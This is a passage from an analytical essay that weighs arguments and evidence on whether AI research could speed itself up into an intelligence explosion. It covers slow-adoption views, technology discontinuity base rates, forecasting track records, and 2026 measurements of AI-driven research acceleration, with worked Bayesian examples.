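Thorstad's own example shows the danger of extending such a curve. In 1960, researchers found that the world's population had been growing hyperbolically and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2026 it is a little over eight billion. For most of history, more people had produced more ideas, which allowed the world to feed more people. This feedback loop ended when richer families began having fewer children.

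AI could restore the loop if profits from AI pay for more chips, which then run more AI researchers. So the population forecast does not show that AI progress will slow down too, though it does show that a long-run curve is a poor guide unless its causes still operate.

### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because engineers have to turn new methods into reliable products and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes could be dangerous.

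This too is independent evidence, and it counts mainly against fast changes in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But an AI company can use a new system in its own laboratory long before hospitals or factories do. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI research can accelerate while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most workplaces even if progress inside AI companies became very fast.

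The electricity comparison is also a weaker guide to AI systems that could do some of the work of adoption themselves, since an electric motor could not redesign a factory. How much this would speed adoption depends on what causes the delay. An AI system might quickly rewrite a company's software but still have to wait for a regulator or a clinical trial.

### Strangeness on every side

Some people dismiss predictions of explosive progress because they make our time seem too special. Holden Karnofsky's *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021) replies that the alternatives are strange too. If humanity eventually spreads across the galaxy, people alive today live at the very beginning of a history that could last billions of years, whether the expansion starts in a hundred years or a hundred thousand. If humanity never spreads, something must stop it permanently, and Karnofsky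 considered that a remarkable thing to be confident about.

In another essay from that year, *This Can't Go On*, he calculated that if the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at that rate must therefore stop within a period that is short compared with how long our species has existed.

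This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that history has no unusual periods. It is a much weaker argument for an intelligence explosion, because the rival views don't all imply strange events in the same years. Steady growth could continue for another 30 years without surprising anyone, even though it can't continue for 8,200. If every view implies that we live early in history, that implication doesn't change the odds between them. A prediction of explosive growth by 2050 also implies something improbable about the next few decades, and that improbability still has to be weighed against the evidence for the prediction.

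Yudkowsky replies that familiar patterns need not continue, because each lasts only as long as its causes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what would have happened to chip progress if the engineers' minds had run on the chips they were improving. Human brains stayed at about the same speed while chips improved, so the historical trend cannot show what happens when the researchers speed up too.

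The same point applied to the alloy bridge, where the record of steel bridges was poor evidence about a new material. It weakens any objection that rests only on extending past growth rates. It does much less to weaken objections based on bottlenecks, since a faster researcher may still have to wait for an experiment. Rejecting the old trend also doesn't establish a new one. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky's 1996 article predicted a singularity by 2021 and that Yudkowsky later withdrew the estimate.

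### Weaker versions of the hypothesis

Several recent replies to Thorstad defend a less extreme claim than the one he attacks. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version rests on better arguments and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in dangerous ways.

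A claim that requires less growth is also less strange, so Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence has less force against it. He could reply that a short burst of growth would not be a break in human history, just as rapid population growth in the twentieth century was not. One reader of *Summary* objects that a few days of growth might be enough for such a break if people were no longer the most intelligent agents in the world afterwards. Another suggests that AI systems need not be vastly more intelligent than people if they can do vastly more intellectual work.

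Whether AI progress could be sudden depends partly on how much copies of the same system can achieve together. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, its co-author imagines copying a talented researcher called Ava. A growing company must eventually hire less able people, but every copy of Ava is as good as the first. A critic replies that the Avas would all have the same blind spots. The critic accepts that the output of a few copies might grow almost in proportion to their number, but expects diminishing returns after that. Neither gives a measurement. The disagreement matters because the paper assumes by default that research effort grows in proportion to the computing power available for it.

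The estimates in the same discussion are uncertain. In the paper's model, progress accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles. For one kind of software, the estimated range is 0.82 to 2.42 doublings, so progress could slow or accelerate rapidly.

### Which step is the strange one

If AI systems become good researchers, an intelligence explosion will probably, but not necessarily, follow. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that AI systems will do AI research as well as people, but only 0.05 that there will be an explosion. Then, conditional on AI systems becoming that good, their credence in an explosion can be at most 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. They can't justify such a low figure just by saying that machines doing research sounds absurd, since they already expect that to happen. They need to be almost certain that diminishing returns, bottlenecks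 or a decision to stop would prevent the explosion.

It also matters which premise made the conclusion seem improbable. Suppose two people each gave Chalmers's conclusion a credence of about 1% in 2010:

| Premise | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| There will be human-level AI | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| If so, AI will surpass every human | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| If so, it will go far beyond them | 0.2 | 0.012 |
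| All three | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If both people become certain of the first premise and change nothing else, the first person's credence in the conclusion rises to 10%, while the second person's stays at about 1%. The first person had mainly found it strange that a machine could match a human, whereas the second found that easy to believe but thought progress would stop soon afterwards.

In surveys cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimate that AI already makes them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Such evidence should matter much more to someone who doubts an intelligence explosion because machine intelligence once sounded absurd than to someone who expects research to become much harder. If the first person still gives an explosion a 1% chance in 2026, they have failed to update. The second may have updated properly and still give it 1%, but they need evidence about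 how quickly research becomes harder.

### The same evidence and two starting credences

Even people who agree on a model can reach different conclusions from it. Suppose two economists plan to measure whether the feedback loop in AI research has passed the threshold for acceleration. Both think a measurement has a 60% chance of being above the threshold if an explosion will happen in the next few decades, and a 10% chance if it won't, since a measurement error or a temporary spurt could also produce such a result. A result above the threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6, and one below it has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

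One economist starts with a credence of 1%, close to the estimate from counting past accelerations per century. The other starts with 30%, based on counting them relative to how much the economy grew in each era.

| Measurements | Started at 1% | Started at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One below the threshold | 0.4% | 16% |
| One above | 6% | 72% |
| Two above | 27% | 94% |
| Three above | 69% | 99% |

After one measurement above the threshold, the first economist still thinks an explosion is unlikely, and the second thinks it is likely. Neither has misused the model, and discussing it further will not resolve their disagreement. They would have to discuss why one started at 1% and the other at 30%. The first might still agree that a 6% chance justifies preparations, as a town may evacuate because of a 5% chance that a dam will fail.

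More evidence brings their credences closer, but the last two rows assume that the measurements are independent. If all three used the same index of AI capability, and the index exaggerated how useful new systems were for research, all three could be wrong, like the two OPERA measurements that relied on the same loose fibre. A better second test would be to check whether AI companies were taking less time to achieve each successive doubling of efficiency, without hiring more researchers or buying more computers.

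## What AI forecasts and technology trends show

Two economists who start with credences of 1% and 30% in an intelligence explosion need a way to decide whose starting point is better. Researchers have counted how often past technologies improved abruptly, and they have begun to score people's predictions about AI. Both records provide only indirect evidence, because no intelligence explosion has happened.

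### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has searched the history of technology for discontinuities. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). The researchers then measured the size of each jump.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once on some measure. They include the first atomic bombs, which raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and one of the new superconductors that had made physicists readier to believe in cold fusion. Grace counts another five events worth between ten and a hundred years of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which includes less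 certain cases, lists 53 events below the top ten.

Ten events in 37 trends, or about one in four, is too high a base rate for technologies in general, because people tend to suggest the cases they remember as sudden. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to show a big discontinuity. Its author guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which would leave four in 50, or 8%, and thought even this might be too high.

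These percentages cover long stretches of history. If 8% of technologies have one such jump in a century, a given technology has about a 0.8% chance of one in the next ten years. But researchers track AI with dozens of measures. If 50 independent measures each had a 1% chance of jumping, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did. A jump on a measure chosen afterwards is therefore weak evidence that AI as a whole has jumped.

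The size of a discontinuity, measured in years of progress, also depends on how fast the trend was growing. If a quantity has been growing by 1% a year, a sudden doubling equals about 70 years of progress. If it has been doubling every year, a jump of a century's progress would be an increase of about 10³⁰ times. AI could therefore improve very quickly without ever producing a jump as large as the ten that Grace found. The survey provides some evidence against sudden jumps in AI progress, but almost none about whether progress will be fast or will accelerate.

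### Arguing for two months

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. It called the project an adversarial collaboration because the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants were all specialists, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and their median was 0.12%. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

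Participants read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. Neither group moved much towards the other. Based on their own estimates of how they would react to the answer, one of the best questions they found should close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The sceptics tended to expect the world to change slowly, so a catastrophe within decades seemed to them an extraordinary claim. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time. The short-term and long-term forecasts are not exactly comparable, because the long-term question also counted large falls in population and very low wellbeing. Still, much of the dispute seems to have been about how quickly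 the world would change.

Expecting slow change is a reasonable starting point, since most things change slowly from one year to the next. An argument about AI can hardly shift such a general expectation, because people formed it from everything else they know. But forecasters can be measurably wrong about how fast AI will progress over a year or two.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had joined one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

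| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

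Todd's own forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most. He had not expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

Forecasts about mathematical research seem to have been even less accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the solution is validated, his forecast receives a logarithmic penalty of 2.66, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected such results, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his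 forecast "pure fantasy".

Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, but only slightly. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Many people discounted their forecasts because the leaders had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Discounting the forecasts by a factor of two or three would have worked well, but ignoring them would have been a mistake.

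This is better evidence than the old collections of technology predictions, because most of these forecasters gave numbers and dates before anyone knew the answers. But the misses are correlated. As Todd explains, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay at the faster rate or fall back. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Anyone who underestimated that trend would have forecast too little progress in mathematics, programming and length of task at once, so the rows of the table are much weaker evidence than four independent tests.

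Eighteen months is also a short period, and earlier forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, but neither happened. Even in Todd's period, sceptics were right about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. So the record is a reason not to doubt a claim about AI's near-term abilities because the pace sounds too fast, but it gives no reason to believe equally fast claims about the economy.

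Forecasters still give distant dates for broader milestones. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform all but the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

These groups recently underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to move such dates earlier, but it is hard to know by how much. The milestone requires success in *every* such occupation, so its date depends on the most difficult one, and AI could excel at mathematics and programming for years before reaching it. But the forecast dates could also be far too late, as the mathematics survey's estimate of about thirty years may have been 28 years too long.

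### Whether progress has sped up

An intelligence explosion would require progress to be accelerating, not just fast, and AI to be the cause. Two sets of figures published in November 2026 bear on both conditions.

OpenAI released the first of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then test its predictions on text they held back, in this case OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 in 2022, and the model that began solving major mathematical problems this year scored about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, taking a geometric average, and the newer model gave it about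 47%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed pretraining loss figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The number seven may be too high. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a 2024 change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so failing to correct for this would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. The change could not explain the steep fall since February, because it came two years earlier.

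A stronger objection is that the fall in loss may come from work that OpenAI had delayed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived within months. Loss would fall this way even if research had not sped up. OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing and a smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. OpenAI knows what its researchers did, and if it wanted to impress people with self-improving AI, it would have had a reason to give automation more credit.

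Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen over time. The loss curve barely reflected the large gains of 2024, so it could also exaggerate the gains of 2026.

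The second set of figures comes from METR's researchers, who spent 11 weeks studying data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and judged that AI now accounted for most of the acceleration.

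Outsiders cannot check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or might look too large because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. In METR's favour, thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that they found it only because they were looking for it.

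In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist gives a rival explanation that does not depend on AI speeding up research. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Anthropic's progress did not double in speed until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they originally did. Instead, each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method later.

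Nostalgebraist's and METR's explanations predict much the same curve up to now, so the curve does little to help us choose between them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a third explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute is compatible with this, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

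Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on how it is measured. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI compared four metrics and found no acceleration on one, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The group suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on tasks like these. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, shows how noisy a popular measure can be. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours.

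### What AI systems contribute to research

If AI is driving the acceleration, it should be doing a large and growing share of the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress.

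Similarly, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks to completing 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code, and people remained central to the research.

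Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks are misleading. He calculates that AI systems can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He finds that the gap at OpenAI has been growing. Real tasks are often ambiguous and depend on other people's work, so this is good evidence that forecasters should not treat a benchmark as a measure of research ability. It is weaker evidence that AI cannot speed up research, since a researcher can benefit from a tool that fails half the time if its failures are easy to spot.

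Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were right, and AI sped up 52% of the work behind each advance twelvefold and the rest not at all, overall progress would be 1/(0.48 + 0.52/12), or about 1.9 times as fast. The calculation shows how a very large gain for individuals can produce a modest one for the company. The result matches METR's estimate, but the match proves little, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the model was new.

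AI systems seem to be weakest at choosing ideas and judging results, the part of research that an explosion would need most. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A research group's tasks differ from an AI developer's, but both involve choosing ideas and judging results.

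A METR test in the summer of 2026 directly measured how much AI models could speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had been competing since 2024 to train it as quickly as possible, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six AI models to improve on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. The two best made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Human improvements had cost roughly $2,500 per 1%, mostly in working time, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. Stronger models have appeared since, and repeating the experiment with them would show whether AI systems can keep finding improvements after the easy ones have gone.

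### What would favour each side

Fast progress was unlikely if AI was about to slow down, but about equally likely whether progress was fast and steady or heading for an explosion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in early 2025 gave a credence of 60% to a slowdown, 30% to fast and steady progress, and 10% to an explosion. They think the progress of the next two years had a probability of 0.1 if a slowdown was coming and 0.6 on either of the other views. The first two rows of the table show the effect on their credences.

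| | Slowdown | Fast and steady | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After two years of fast progress | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Then the pace doubles again | 2% | 37% | 61% |
| Or the pace stays the same | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Or the pace falls back | 67% | 25% | 8% |

Credence in an explosion doubles to 20% because the slowdown has become much less credible. Fast and steady progress is still three times as credible as an explosion, as it was at the start, and only what happens next can change that ratio. The last three rows assume that the probability of a further doubling of the pace is 0.02 under the slowdown view, 0.1 under steady progress and 0.5 under an explosion. In the same order, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.8 and 0.4 for an unchanged pace, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a return to the old pace.

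OpenAI's loss curve will provide early evidence about the pace. Pachocki expects further new abilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. To get there from 0.76, a company would need about five or six months at the rate since February, or around three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right about the backlog, loss should fall much more slowly once OpenAI has used up its delayed research. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, in which case loss should fall faster.

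Capability scores can help distinguish METR's explanation from nostalgebraist's. If a new training method gave Anthropic a one-time gain, its capability index should keep rising at its current rate. If AI progress is speeding up further AI research, that rate should increase again, and so should OpenAI's. An increase that merely followed a rise in spending would favour Imas and Garicano's explanation.

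The most direct evidence on whether an intelligence explosion could happen without more hardware would be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In many models, this ratio must be above 1 for such an explosion. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why companies could overestimate the ratio. Some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and companies usually test this year's algorithms with more computing power than they had last year. Some of the measured improvement may therefore depend on growth in computing power, which would hardly grow during an explosion driven by software alone.

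In one of Davidson's invented examples, new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones when the company tests them at this year's scale, but only 2.5 times at last year's. If research inputs had tripled between the two years, the ratio would be about 1.1 using the first figure and 0.83 using the second, on opposite sides of the threshold. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months. He wants them to publish what their new algorithms achieve with the old amount of computing power, which would let outsiders calculate the ratio.

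Comparing companies' models helps show whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. According to thezvi, Microsoft tested one of its models on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, this puts it four or five months behind the model that scored 0.76. If the gap stayed this small, that would be evidence against a single project suddenly pulling away, even if all projects were accelerating, but it would be evidence for it if the gap kept widening while Microsoft spent as much as OpenAI.
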